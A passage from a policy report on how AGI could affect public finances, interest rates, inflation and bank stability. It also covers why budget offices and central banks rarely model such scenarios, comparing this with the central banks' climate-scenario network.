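In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, the labour share would fall from about 60 to 44 per cent, almost exactly as far as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, but over thirty years instead of less than four. Congress would therefore have several chances to change the tax system. The Windfall Trust's worst case has larger tax losses within ten years, but for an average country and not for any government's actual budget. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) simulates the fiscal effects of several combinations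 of unemployment and growth across OECD countries, but for generative AI, not AGI. Korinek and Lockwood consider full AGI, but as a problem in tax theory, and they do not project a path for debt.

A rough calculation can combine the two kinds of model. If the federal government taxed the extra income in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario at Dynan and colleagues' 15 per cent rate for capital, it would collect about 4.9 per cent of the GDP the country would have had without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9 per cent of GDP, so the revenue would pay for only around half of that and leave nothing to reduce the existing deficit.

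Full AGI could be easier for a government to afford if it could tax the profits. Extending the OBR's arithmetic until wages disappear gives a tax loss of 7.6 per cent of GDP, which leaves revenue at about 30 per cent. If GDP had also doubled, the government would have about 60 per cent more revenue in real terms than without AI. But its population would have no wages, and if most of the profits belonged to foreign companies, the government would not collect much of that extra revenue.

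## Scenarios for interest rates, inflation and financial stability

Every debt projection needs an interest rate, and a central bank has to work out what determines it. To model AGI, the bank would need a path for the neutral rate (r*), the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. It would also need a way to judge inflation while some prices were collapsing, a measure of spare capacity that did not rely on employment, and an estimate of which borrowers would default. Economists disagree on whether AI would raise or lower the neutral rate.

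### Two forces on the neutral rate

In the Bank of England presentation of June 2026, Korinek described two opposing forces on the neutral interest rate. AI investment pushes the rate up, because companies that want to build data centres compete for savings. Fear of job loss pushes it down, because worried workers spend less and save more. The strength of the second force depends on household finances, since workers with large debts and few savings would have to cut back most.

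Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a policymaker who expects the first force to dominate and has already modestly raised their estimate of r*. This policymaker thinks households could save less because they will expect faster wage growth. PIMCO, a large bond investor, sees evidence of the opposite in how long-term yields move around AI model releases. It thinks AI may lower neutral rates for some years because people will save as a precaution. Much of this disagreement is about how households expect AI to affect their pay, which a central bank could measure with a survey.

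The two forces could also act one after the other. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published a model of this in June, and its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes four scenarios.

| BIS scenario | Growth | Labour share | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% a year | Holds up better than in the demand bottleneck | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Higher by a constant margin | Holds up better than in the demand bottleneck | Rises |
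| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below its old trend | Falls, but less than under transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its old level |

In the demand bottleneck scenario, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who invest more of it in AI. Firms eventually foresee too few customers to justify automating the next task, so they stop, even though AI could do more. Whether this happens depends on how much AI companies' profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition reduces their margins and how soon their products become obsolete. Nobody has good estimates of these yet.

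### From expected growth to interest rates

Economists usually derive the link between growth and interest rates from a household deciding whether to save one more pound, which would become 1 + r pounds next year. The household values a pound next year less than a pound today, both because it is impatient (ρ) and because, if it expects to be richer next year, it will have less need of an extra pound then. A curvature term, γ, measures how quickly that need declines as consumption rises. If γ is 1, a household that consumes twice as much values an extra pound half as much, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much.

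The household is content with its saving when a pound is worth the same to it spent or saved:

1 = (1 + r) / [(1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ]

Here g is the growth of consumption per person. For small numbers, this is approximately:

r = ρ + γ × g

If everyone expects to be much richer, everyone wants to borrow now and repay later. Each borrower needs a lender, so the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. If people discount the future at 1 per cent a year and their utility function has a curvature of 1, the real interest rate is 2 per cent when growth is 1 per cent a year and 31 per cent when growth is 30 per cent.

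This simple version of the rule assumes that people know how fast their consumption will grow. Uncertainty lowers the interest rate because people save in case things turn out badly. Fear of job loss has this effect, so a forecaster who used only the simple version would leave out the second of Korinek's two forces.

### The neutral rate once AGI has arrived

For an economy that already has AGI, Korinek gave the Bank of England audience a different formula:

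r* = A − δ

A is the annual output of a unit of machine capital, as a share of its value, and δ is the share that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. In today's economy, the return on machines falls as firms buy more of them, because each new machine has fewer workers to operate it. Under AGI, machines would need no workers, so the return would stay the same however many machines firms bought, unless energy or materials ran short. Nobody would lend for less than they could earn by owning machines, and competition among lenders would stop them from charging more.

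In Korinek and Suh's AGI cases, machines produce output worth 50 per cent of their value each year and depreciate by 10 per cent, so the neutral rate would be 40 per cent. With their values of 4 per cent for impatience, 2 for curvature and 18 per cent for growth, the saving rule also gives an r of 4 + 2 × 18, or 40 per cent. Under AGI, however, technology sets the interest rate, and growth adjusts until the saving rule holds. If machines produced only 30 per cent of their value each year, the neutral rate would be 20 per cent.

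A central bank that kept its real policy rate at 3 per cent in such an economy would let people borrow at 3 per cent to buy machines that earned 40 per cent. Demand for machines would soar and the economy would overheat. If the bank raised the rate to 40 per cent, a government with large debts to refinance would be in serious trouble. The transformative scenario in the BIS report is far milder. Its chart goes up to only 2 per cent for the neutral rate in 2040 and 5 per cent for growth in the decades to 2060.

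The 40 per cent return also needs care because it is measured in machines. Korinek expects the price of machine-made goods to keep falling if AI remains under control. Suppose an investor starts the year with 100 machines and ends it with 140, but the price of a machine falls by 20 per cent relative to consumer prices. Measured in what households buy, the investor's wealth has grown from 100 to 112, a real return of 12 per cent. A central bank would have to decide which prices to use before it could say what the neutral rate was.

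### Reading AGI forecasts from bond yields

If investors expected AGI soon, long-term real interest rates should already be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this reasoning to AI that raises world growth above 30 per cent a year and AI that causes human extinction. Either prospect would raise interest rates by giving people less reason to save, because they would expect to be much richer or might not live to use their savings. An extinction risk of 5 per cent a year would add about 5 percentage points to the interest rate.

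Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, so good and bad forecasts about AI push their prices in opposite directions. The winning AI company might also be private, or a government might take its profits. Higher interest rates would reduce the present value of future profits, so even good news about growth could lower share prices.

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields show real interest rates directly, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates from 0.2 to 1 point. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The main results exclude jumps in expected growth of more than half a point between surveys, so using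 them to predict the effect of a 30-point jump means extrapolating far beyond the range they cover.

The evidence on extinction risk is indirect. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect shorter lives, but they cannot show how a bond market would react to a threat to everyone at once.

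In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Barhoumi and colleagues also find little sign in current real rates that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon.

Low interest rates are much stronger evidence against confidence in AGI than against a modest chance of it. The table applies the saving rule, with impatience of 1 per cent and curvature of 1, to a hypothetical case. Consumption grows by 1 per cent a year for five years, then either continues at that pace or grows by 30 per cent a year for the next five.

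| Chance of 30 per cent growth in years six to ten | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| Certain | 15.7% |

A 10 per cent chance of AGI adds less than one percentage point to real interest rates, because people save mainly in case they do not become rich. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.2 per cent in September 2026, or about 3 per cent in real terms if investors expected inflation of a little over 2 per cent. That real yield would be consistent with a small chance of AGI within the decade, but also with no chance, since the BIS links this year's pressure on long-term yields to worries about public finances.

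Another objection is that average growth may be a poor guide to interest rates if the gains go to a few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6 to over 20 per cent, so the owners of risky capital earn the high returns and ordinary lenders do not. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that competition for wealth could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. In these models, interest rates depend heavily on what people expect their wealth to do for them after AGI arrives.

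Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI gave people more of what they already had, an extra pound would matter less to them. If it invented a treatment that added decades to their lives, they might want to save as much as possible to pay for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, though not the link between extinction risk and interest rates. They also accept that the link with growth would fail if people cared only about how much they consumed compared with others.

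A central bank therefore needs at least two AGI scenarios, one with a very high neutral rate and one with a near-zero rate on safe assets, and it cannot infer from bond yields which to expect.

### Inflation when machine goods get cheaper

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, expect that AI could raise inflation at first and lower it later, as productivity gains spread. Cingari (2026), in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*, reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that higher electricity costs will add 0.2 percentage points to US inflation in 2026 and 0.15 points in 2027. Households may also spend more before productivity improves, because they expect higher incomes or own shares that have risen in value.

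Inflation in the first phase depends heavily on the policy response. In the model in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, good news about future productivity raises inflation, and the rise is much larger if the Federal Reserve keeps its interest rate unchanged. When the productivity gains arrive, they raise the neutral rate, so the unchanged policy rate stimulates the economy even more and inflation stays above target. This is a reason not to cut rates early in the expectation that AI will eventually make things cheaper. Kevin Warsh has compared the AI boom to the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan kept policy looser than the usual rules suggested and prices stayed stable. But he also told senators that policymakers could not yet rely on gains from AI.

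Under AGI, the inflation rate would become hard to interpret. Korinek expects goods made by machines to keep getting cheaper while work that needs a "human touch" becomes the bottleneck. Suppose machine-made goods and human services each make up half of household spending, and the price of the goods falls by 20 per cent in a year. A central bank with a 2 per cent inflation target would need the price of human services to rise by 24 per cent. If it held that rise to 2 per cent instead, overall prices would fall by 9 per cent.

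Neither result is obviously right. Inflation of 24 per cent in nursing and childcare would hurt people who depended on these services, including displaced workers. Some economists would let prices fall when production becomes cheaper, which is less worrying than prices falling in a slump. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses why inflation targeting may fall short in this situation, as well as George Selgin's *Less Than Zero*, which argues for letting prices fall as productivity rises.

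Falling prices make debts more burdensome, because most debts are fixed in money. After a 9 per cent fall, a mortgage costs about 10 per cent more in real terms, and a borrower whose wages have also fallen may be unable to keep up the payments. Central banks also cannot cut interest rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. With prices falling by 9 per cent a year, a policy rate of zero is a real rate of about 10 per cent. That would be too low if the neutral real rate were 40 per cent, and far too high if the neutral rate were close to zero.

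### When unemployment no longer measures spare capacity

Central banks normally take high unemployment as a sign that the economy could produce more without raising inflation. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that this sign would become less reliable as capacity came to depend less on human employment. A shortage of chips or electricity could hold back production while millions of people were out of work.

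The Taylor rule, a common rough guide to interest rates, shows how large the mistake could be. The original rule lowers the policy rate by half a percentage point for every 1 per cent that output falls short of capacity. Economists often treat an extra point of unemployment as an output shortfall of about 2 per cent. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, unemployment is about 8 points higher than it would be without AI, so a central bank applying the rule this way would set its rate about 8 points lower, even though the economy was growing by 15 per cent a year.

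Interest rates might also affect spending differently. According to *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy* (2026), from SEACEN, a research and training centre for Asian central banks, firms might meet higher demand by running more software instead of hiring. A rate cut would then raise wages less and the value of shares and other assets more. The usual relationship between unemployment and inflation, which central banks use to estimate many of their models, could become weaker or less stable.

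A central bank could look at other measures of capacity, such as the rental price of computing, waiting times for electricity connections and vacancies in jobs that still need people. These would at least show where the shortages were. In the New York Fed staff report *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, Lenzu (2026) similarly recommends paying more attention to firms' costs and relying less on simple relationships between inflation and slack.

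### The case for leaving displaced workers to fiscal policy

Korinek calls monetary policy a "blunt instrument" when job losses reduce demand in only part of the economy. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, for example, wages fall in cognitive occupations but rise sharply elsewhere. A rate cut meant to help unemployed accountants would also raise demand for electricians, who would already be scarce. It would make machines cheaper to finance as well, which could speed up the loss of office jobs. A government could instead send money only to the people who needed it.

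This argument is strong as long as the government acts. If it doesn't, displaced workers could cut their spending so much that the economy runs short of demand, as in the BIS bottleneck scenario. BIS also cites a model by Fornaro and Wolf in which automation shifts income to owners, who spend less of it, and interest rates fall as far as they can without restoring demand. At that point, the central bank and the unemployed could not wait for the legislature to agree on a new benefit.

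The Federal Reserve would have a further difficulty, because Congress has told it to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices. It could argue that maximum employment had fallen, but it would have to do so while perhaps one worker in eight was unemployed. A finance ministry and central bank could agree in advance when support payments would start and what the central bank would do if the payments were late.

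### Debt, valuations and defaults

AI companies used to pay for most of their investment out of earnings but now borrow much more. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI companies raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had about $200 billion of loans to AI-related companies in 2025, compared with almost nothing in 2016. AI companies' share of the US stock market rose from 24 to 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

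Competition may push the companies to invest too much. If each expects only a few to survive, it has a reason to spend heavily even when the industry as a whole cannot earn the money back. *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026), a speech by the head of the BIS, also describes "circular financing", in which chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI firms that promise to buy their chips and computing. This can make it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the demand is real.

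Barhoumi and colleagues point out that the danger is greatest during the transition, when share prices and debts reflect gains that have not yet arrived. Chips also become obsolete quickly, so a lender that seizes a failed data centre may recover little. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend better data on lenders' exposure to AI, larger capital buffers and stress tests against falling valuations. They also raise the possibility of emergency central bank loans to large non-bank financial firms. Such loans could encourage risk-taking unless the firms accepted closer supervision first.

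Lenzu identifies a risk that central banks would struggle to manage with interest rates alone. Companies might become less efficient for a while as they reorganise around AI, which would raise costs and prices, while optimism kept share prices high. Raising interest rates would restrain inflation but could bring down the stock market, while lowering them would support share prices but add to inflation.

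Job losses would also threaten lenders. In the IMF exercise, participants expected mass displacement under runaway diffusion to cause defaults, particularly at banks with a lot of consumer lending. The gains would go mainly to AI-intensive firms and new entrants, while many of the losses would fall on people who had borrowed against their old salaries.

Suppose 8 per cent of a bank's mortgage borrowers lose their jobs, half of them default and the bank loses a quarter of each defaulted loan. The total loss is 1 per cent of its mortgages. If house prices fell so far that the bank lost half of each defaulted loan, the total would be 2 per cent. A strong bank could probably absorb either loss, but a lender whose customers are mostly in one city of office workers might not. Office workers with high salaries usually look like safe borrowers, so past default rates would be a poor guide.

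### Why an AI bust is a different test

Supervisors need to test banks against two scenarios. The AI investment boom could collapse if the technology falls short of expectations, and workers could lose their jobs if it succeeds.

| | AI bust | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI earns too little to repay investors | AI replaces most workers |
| Output | Falls in a recession | Probably grows fast |
| Unemployment | Rises, then recovers | May stay high while output grows |
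| AI company shares | Fall | Could rise or fall |
| Neutral rate | Probably falls as investment drops | Could be very high or near zero |
| Likely defaults | AI companies, their suppliers and firms that borrowed to build data centres | Displaced workers and firms that AI undercuts |
| Precedents | Railways in the 1840s, dotcom companies around 2000 | None |

A bust would fit easily into existing bank stress tests. Supervisors could combine a fall in share prices with a recession and use the dotcom crash to judge the size of both. The BIS notes that the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms were all based on real breakthroughs, attracted more capital than they could repay and ended in economy-wide recessions.

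The usual models could predict that loan losses would fall under AGI when they would actually rise, because strong growth has meant fewer defaults in the past. A bank that entered growth of 15 per cent into a model based on that history would predict very small losses, even if unemployment was 12 per cent. The supervisor would therefore have to specify incomes separately for different occupations and for capital owners.

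Both events could also happen. Investors might lose confidence in 2027, as in the slower IMF scenario, and AI might still replace most workers a few years later. A bank weakened by the bust would then have less capital to cover losses on loans to displaced workers. Passing a test for an AI bust would therefore not show that a bank was ready for AGI.

### What central banks have published

Several central bankers have discussed something close to AGI, but mostly without numerical estimates. In the speech *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future* (Barr, 2025), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, compared incremental progress with a transformative case in which AI itself directs scientific research. He thought the transformative case might require new financial institutions to handle transactions among households, businesses and AI agents. He saw a risk of a market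 correction in the incremental case, where investors had expected more progress. He gave no figures for output or interest rates.

A year later, Barr (2026) returned to the subject with three scenarios in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* Lichtenberg (2026) reported that one was a "jobless boom" that left many people "essentially unemployable". Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) reported that, at the other extreme, AI adoption stalled completely. Barr found current research most consistent with gradual change.

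*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr at the Dallas Fed, charts hypothetical paths for US GDP per person to 2050, including one where superintelligent machines end scarcity and another where they cause human extinction. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either much weight. They preferred a path where AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would make GDP per person only a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. The chart became well known for including extinction, but its extreme paths are not based on a model, and it does not cover inflation or interest rates.

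Other publications deal with nearer-term problems. Bank of Canada's *AI Paradox* examines why productivity growth has stayed weak while AI has improved so fast. The European Central Bank's best-known recent work is about using AI. Cingari describes an April 2026 blog post in which four ECB economists explained how a machine-learning model with about 60 indicators helps them track inflation. The model correctly signalled higher core inflation twice in 2025, but because it was trained on past inflation, it is unlikely to work well in an economy run by machines. The Bank of England hosted Korinek's keynote, which gave Korinek's views, not the Bank's.

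| Publication | Subject | Anything near AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, June 2026 | Growth, labour share and the neutral rate in four scenarios | Yes, with modelled figures |
| Hernández de Cos, September 2026 | The same model's implications for central banks | Yes, explosive growth, but no new figures |
| Wynne and Derr, 2025 | GDP per person to 2050 | Yes, as hypothetical lines on a chart |
| SEACEN, 2026 | Three paths for AI and monetary policy | Yes, in words only |
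| Barr's speeches, 2025 and 2026 | Jobs, the economy and finance | Close, in words only |
| Lenzu, 2026 | Inflation, neutral benchmarks and financial stability | No separate AGI case |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, July 2026 | Investment, trade, inflation and borrowing in the near term | No |
| St. Louis Fed | Expected productivity gains and inflation | No |
| Bank of Canada | AI and weak productivity growth | No |
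| ECB blog post, April 2026 | Forecasting inflation with machine learning | No |

The BIS model is the most useful starting point for a central bank because it connects automation, the labour share and the neutral rate. Hernández de Cos adds that inflation would rise with the neutral rate if expected productivity gains boosted demand, and fall with it in the demand bottleneck. A central bank would still have to add a policy rate with a lower limit, separate prices for machine goods and human services, and banks' losses on loans to displaced workers. It could then run the transformative and bottleneck cases at the speed of the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario to see whether its usual response to unemployment would make things worse.

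## Obstacles to adoption in official bodies

Economists at a large budget office or central bank could already run rough versions of most of these calculations, but they seldom do. Some of the clearest evidence on why comes from a House of Lords hearing on 21 July 2026 with David Miles and Tom Josephs, members of the committee responsible for the OBR's forecasts, and Laura Gardiner, its chief of staff. They treat AI as a serious uncertainty in the uncorrected transcript, the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *OBR* (2026), but the growth cases they describe stop far short of AGI.

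### Legal remits

Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the OBR must take account of relevant government policies but "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". The ban is sensible, because an unelected office that published the benefits of a tax no minister had proposed would soon be drawn into a party political argument.

Despite the ban, the official notes to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* permit "non-policy scenarios", such as the effect of demographic pressures, and leave the OBR free to choose its methods. The OBR could therefore model a collapse in wages under today's tax and benefit rules. It could not then compare a universal basic income with a higher VAT unless the government had adopted one of them. Josephs told the Lords that the OBR's job is to cost the responses governments choose, not to design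 them. The Treasury, which is not subject to the ban, would have to do that.

Parliament could also widen the OBR's remit. The OBR's *Are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies?* notes that the Dutch CPB already assesses opposition parties' plans, but a Treasury review in 2015 recommended leaving the British law unchanged.

Even within its remit, the OBR has to decide what unchanged policy means. Gardiner said that if tax thresholds rose only with prices for fifty years, more than two-thirds of workers would pay the higher rate of income tax. Under AGI, equally odd results could appear within five years. The OBR could handle them as it handled the state pension this year, by publishing the cost under several rules.

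In the United States, the Budget Act requires baseline projections that assume current law, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*. The Act does not stop CBO from also publishing projections based on other assumptions, and CBO does so. In practice, this work is limited because Congress sets CBO's priorities and the budget committees' requests come first.

### Models fitted to a stable labour share

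Economists can estimate how the public finances respond to a change only if something similar has happened before. The US labour share has declined very slowly for decades, so the data contain little information about a fall of 15 percentage points.

Spending models have a similar weakness. Dynan and colleagues report that when CBO tests faster productivity growth, it holds Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years and assumes that growth has no effect on food assistance or veterans' benefits. These assumptions cause little error when growth is half a percentage point faster, but they would fail in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where many more people would qualify for food assistance despite very fast growth.

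The best argument for caution comes from a long dispute over "dynamic scoring", the practice of including a bill's effects on the whole economy in its official cost estimate. In *Dynamic Scoring*, Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) are fairly sympathetic to the idea but conclude that research in some areas is too thin to support a credible estimate. For federal infrastructure permits, for example, CBO has suitable models but not enough evidence to put into them. Research on AI and the labour share is at least as thin.

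This is a good reason to keep a large fall in the labour share out of a baseline or the official cost of a bill, but a weaker reason to refuse a scenario like the OBR's in July, where the fall is an assumption, not an estimate.

### Missing evidence in today's statistics

Miles said that the effect of AI "has not emerged yet" when asked what signs of it the OBR could see, and he described media accounts of mass replacement as "stories about the future at the moment". He would look first for companies that were cutting back heavily on hiring despite being confident about demand for their products.

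American data are similar. During the pandemic, firms kept staff they did not need. Luck compared US industries and found that the unwinding of this labour hoarding explained the recent rise in productivity growth, while none of six measures of AI exposure had a statistically significant effect. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reported no widespread displacement of workers, although it found that an employment gap linked to AI had widened to 19 per cent among young workers.

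It is reasonable to want evidence first, since a forecaster who ignores the data can justify almost any number. But CBO and the OBR already include a small AI boost in their central forecasts without having waited for that evidence. CBO added its boost in February 2026. Even small boosts affect deficits. According to Luck, an error of 0.1 percentage points a year in productivity growth changes US deficits by about $300 billion over ten years.

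Baroness Penn, a member of the Lords committee, raised a more serious problem with waiting: if AI changes the economy quickly, there may be little time between the first clear signal and a large effect. The OBR alternates each year between long-term projections and studies of particular risks, so a subject that misses its turn might wait two years.

Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015 and wrote the four US debt scenarios with Dynan and Sheiner, draws a different conclusion from the uncertainty. He told The Center Square in July that he would assume a bigger AI boost than CBO does, though "I don't think anybody can know" the figure. He therefore favours policies that work like insurance. His first choice is job training and placement for people who lose work for any reason. Congress could expand both without first establishing whether AI caused the job losses. He said he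 had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending, and called it "definitely behind".

### Staff and time

Official bodies have a lot of work besides scenario planning. In 2025, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published 779 cost estimates and 102 reports and other analytical products, and answered thousands of requests for technical help (CBO 2026). Its staff are mostly economists and budget analysts, with a few specialists such as demographers and engineers. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is much smaller, as Parliament intended.

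Time is a major constraint on budget offices, as dynamic scoring shows. Elmendorf and colleagues agree with critics of dynamic scoring that a dynamic estimate nearly always takes substantially longer than a conventional one, but also found that CBO and Congress's tax staff had cut some of the extra time by investing in models and gaining experience. An AGI scenario would probably follow the same pattern, with most of the extra time needed in the first year.

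Budget economists can take the projected path of AI from people who follow the technology, as the OBR takes its population figures from the national statistics office, so they do not need to become AI experts. But they need to know enough to notice when a scenario is inconsistent, for example when robots replace builders but construction wages keep rising.

### Credibility and markets

CBO has reason to be careful with its reputation. GovInfo's *Congressional Budget Office*, an index of congressional business, lists a House resolution of January 2026 to remove Swagel as CBO's director. Under such pressure, CBO might well hesitate to publish a table showing 15 per cent growth.

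However, caution can damage credibility too. Writing about dynamic scoring, Elmendorf and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in estimates that leave out responses they expect to see. The OBR already faces a version of this problem. Miles told the Lords that two recent Nobel laureates disagree completely about AI's effect on productivity, with Acemoglu expecting a negligible effect and Philippe Aghion a transformational one. The OBR's central case assumes a "meaningful but definitely not transformational" effect. Miles admitted that even the OBR's "significant upside" might turn out too pessimistic, which is a strong argument for adding a case beyond it.

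The OBR's baseline is itself contentious, with debt reaching about 300 per cent of GDP by the 2070s. Josephs told the committee that a scenario with a major economic shock roughly every ten years was more plausible than the baseline, which assumes smooth growth. Investors have still bought British government bonds, presumably because they understand that the projections assume unchanged policy.

Publishing scenarios is riskier for a central bank than for other official bodies because it sets the interest rate. If it published a scenario with a neutral rate of 20 per cent, some investors might take it as a hint about future policy and sell long-term bonds. The bank could reduce this risk by publishing the scenario on a fixed date alongside its stress tests, or by working from the scenarios the BIS has already published.

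### A growth scenario as an excuse to borrow

In 2025 CBO calculated that US debt would level off at about 113 per cent of GDP if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than expected. CBO did not attribute the faster growth to AI, but the investment firm Apollo suggested that "AI could solve the US fiscal problem", according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025).

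Politicians have read even a cautious report optimistically. In December 2024, at the request of the House Budget Committee, CBO published its first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*. The report contains no budget projection, and CBO wrote that it was uncertain whether AI would raise or lower revenue and spending. The House Budget Committee (2024) presented the request as a step towards "reducing the deficit and restoring fiscal stability". A month later, in *President Trump Launches Government Modernization Effort Through DOGE* (2025), it cited the same report to support a drive to cut government costs.

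Miles objected on moral grounds to borrowing against an AI boom. Future living standards may be so high that today's tax rises prove unnecessary, but he asked whether anyone would really want to "roll the dice for a future generation". Delay is also expensive; according to Josephs, dealing with the long-term pressures early would cost around half as much as waiting a couple of decades.

If an official body withholds a high-growth scenario, politicians can still promise an AI boom by quoting banks and AI companies. A better safeguard is to publish the favourable case together with the choices it depends on, as the OBR does with its higher-productivity scenario. Miles estimated that productivity growth of about 2.2 per cent a year, the average from 1945 to 2000, would keep debt near its present share of GDP. In a second version, public spending keeps pace with GDP, and Gardiner said debt then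 ends up close to the baseline. An AGI scenario would need a third version in which the labour share falls. Elmendorf's own favourable results depend on inaction that he says he neither expects nor recommends.

### The case that AGI is too remote

A more basic objection is that official bodies would be preparing for the wrong future. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to come "over decades".

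Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will keep improving, but that companies, laws and working habits change slowly however good the technology becomes, so the impressive AI results of 2026 do not refute their view. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe concrete long-range scenarios as meaningful only to people who expect superintelligence soon. One of their examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 proved remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

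A small office that spends time on AGI has less time for problems that are almost certain to arrive. The OBR's candidates for detailed study next year are education spending, the largest area of public spending it has not yet studied in this way, and the cost of adapting to climate change. Acemoglu's latest productivity estimate also supports the sceptics. It is about 0.55 per cent over a decade, even lower than his earlier one, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

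The usual reply is that a scenario is cheap compared with being unprepared. Suppose three economists spend six months on one, at a cost of £200,000. If the chance of AGI is 1 per cent, the work pays for itself as long as it would save the government at least £20 million when AGI arrives, which is a tiny sum in a national budget. This calculation assumes that the scenario would lead to a useful decision.

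The two sides are closer than they first appear. A government that wants to be resilient still has to find out which of its systems would break, which is the purpose of a stress test. Narayanan and Kapoor place their own expectations for AI's effect on labour at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the acceleration in AI around the start of 2026 had surprised him. He now thinks that AI will "definitely" be able to do 10 per cent of jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who come from both camps, agree that governments should build the capacity to track AI.

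On balance, the objection is a persuasive reason for a small office not to spend a large share of its time on AGI, but it does not justify spending none.

### The precedent of climate scenarios

Central banks have already built shared scenarios for climate change, a risk outside their usual models. In December 2017, central banks and financial regulators from eight countries, including China, France, Germany and the UK, founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS). Central Banking reports that the Banque de France supplied a small secretariat. The NGFS calls itself a "coalition of the willing", so its founders did not need every government to agree. This helped because US policy had made agreement on climate through the G20 difficult.

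The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) published its first climate scenarios on 24 June 2020, two and a half years after it was founded (Markets Media, 2020). Climate scientists and economists from IIASA in Austria and the Potsdam Institute in Germany helped design them. Central banks then used the scenarios widely. According to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second version in stress tests. By March 2025 the network had 144 members.

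Scenarios for the near future took much longer to produce. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, notes that the first set covering only the years to 2030 appeared in May 2025, after five versions of the long-term set and requests from users.

In November 2024 the NGFS tripled its estimate of the damage from climate change, to about 15 per cent of world GDP by 2050 with 2°C of warming. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* objected that the scenarios still assumed strong growth despite the warming. The new estimate relied on a paper in *Nature* by three Potsdam researchers. When other academics criticised the paper, the NGFS posted a disclaimer and reminded users that its scenarios "are not forecasts". *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025, after banks and supervisors had been using the figures for about a year.

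A shared source can spread an error well beyond the network. An opinion column in the Western Standard relays a claim by the climate policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. that the paper had also influenced CBO, the OBR, the OECD and the World Bank. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* rightly argues that a dispute over the right damage figure does not remove the threat, but a bank that has to hold capital against a loss needs the figure.

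An AI network could copy the voluntary membership and the small secretariat, but it would have less research to build on. The climate scenarios started from an established set of research pathways for population, income and energy use, which the NGFS (2024) still updates and uses. There are only a handful of recent economic models of AI, and the most detailed one for the next few years comes from an AI company. Climate scientists can also use physics to estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, while economists have no similar law that links AI capability to output or wages.

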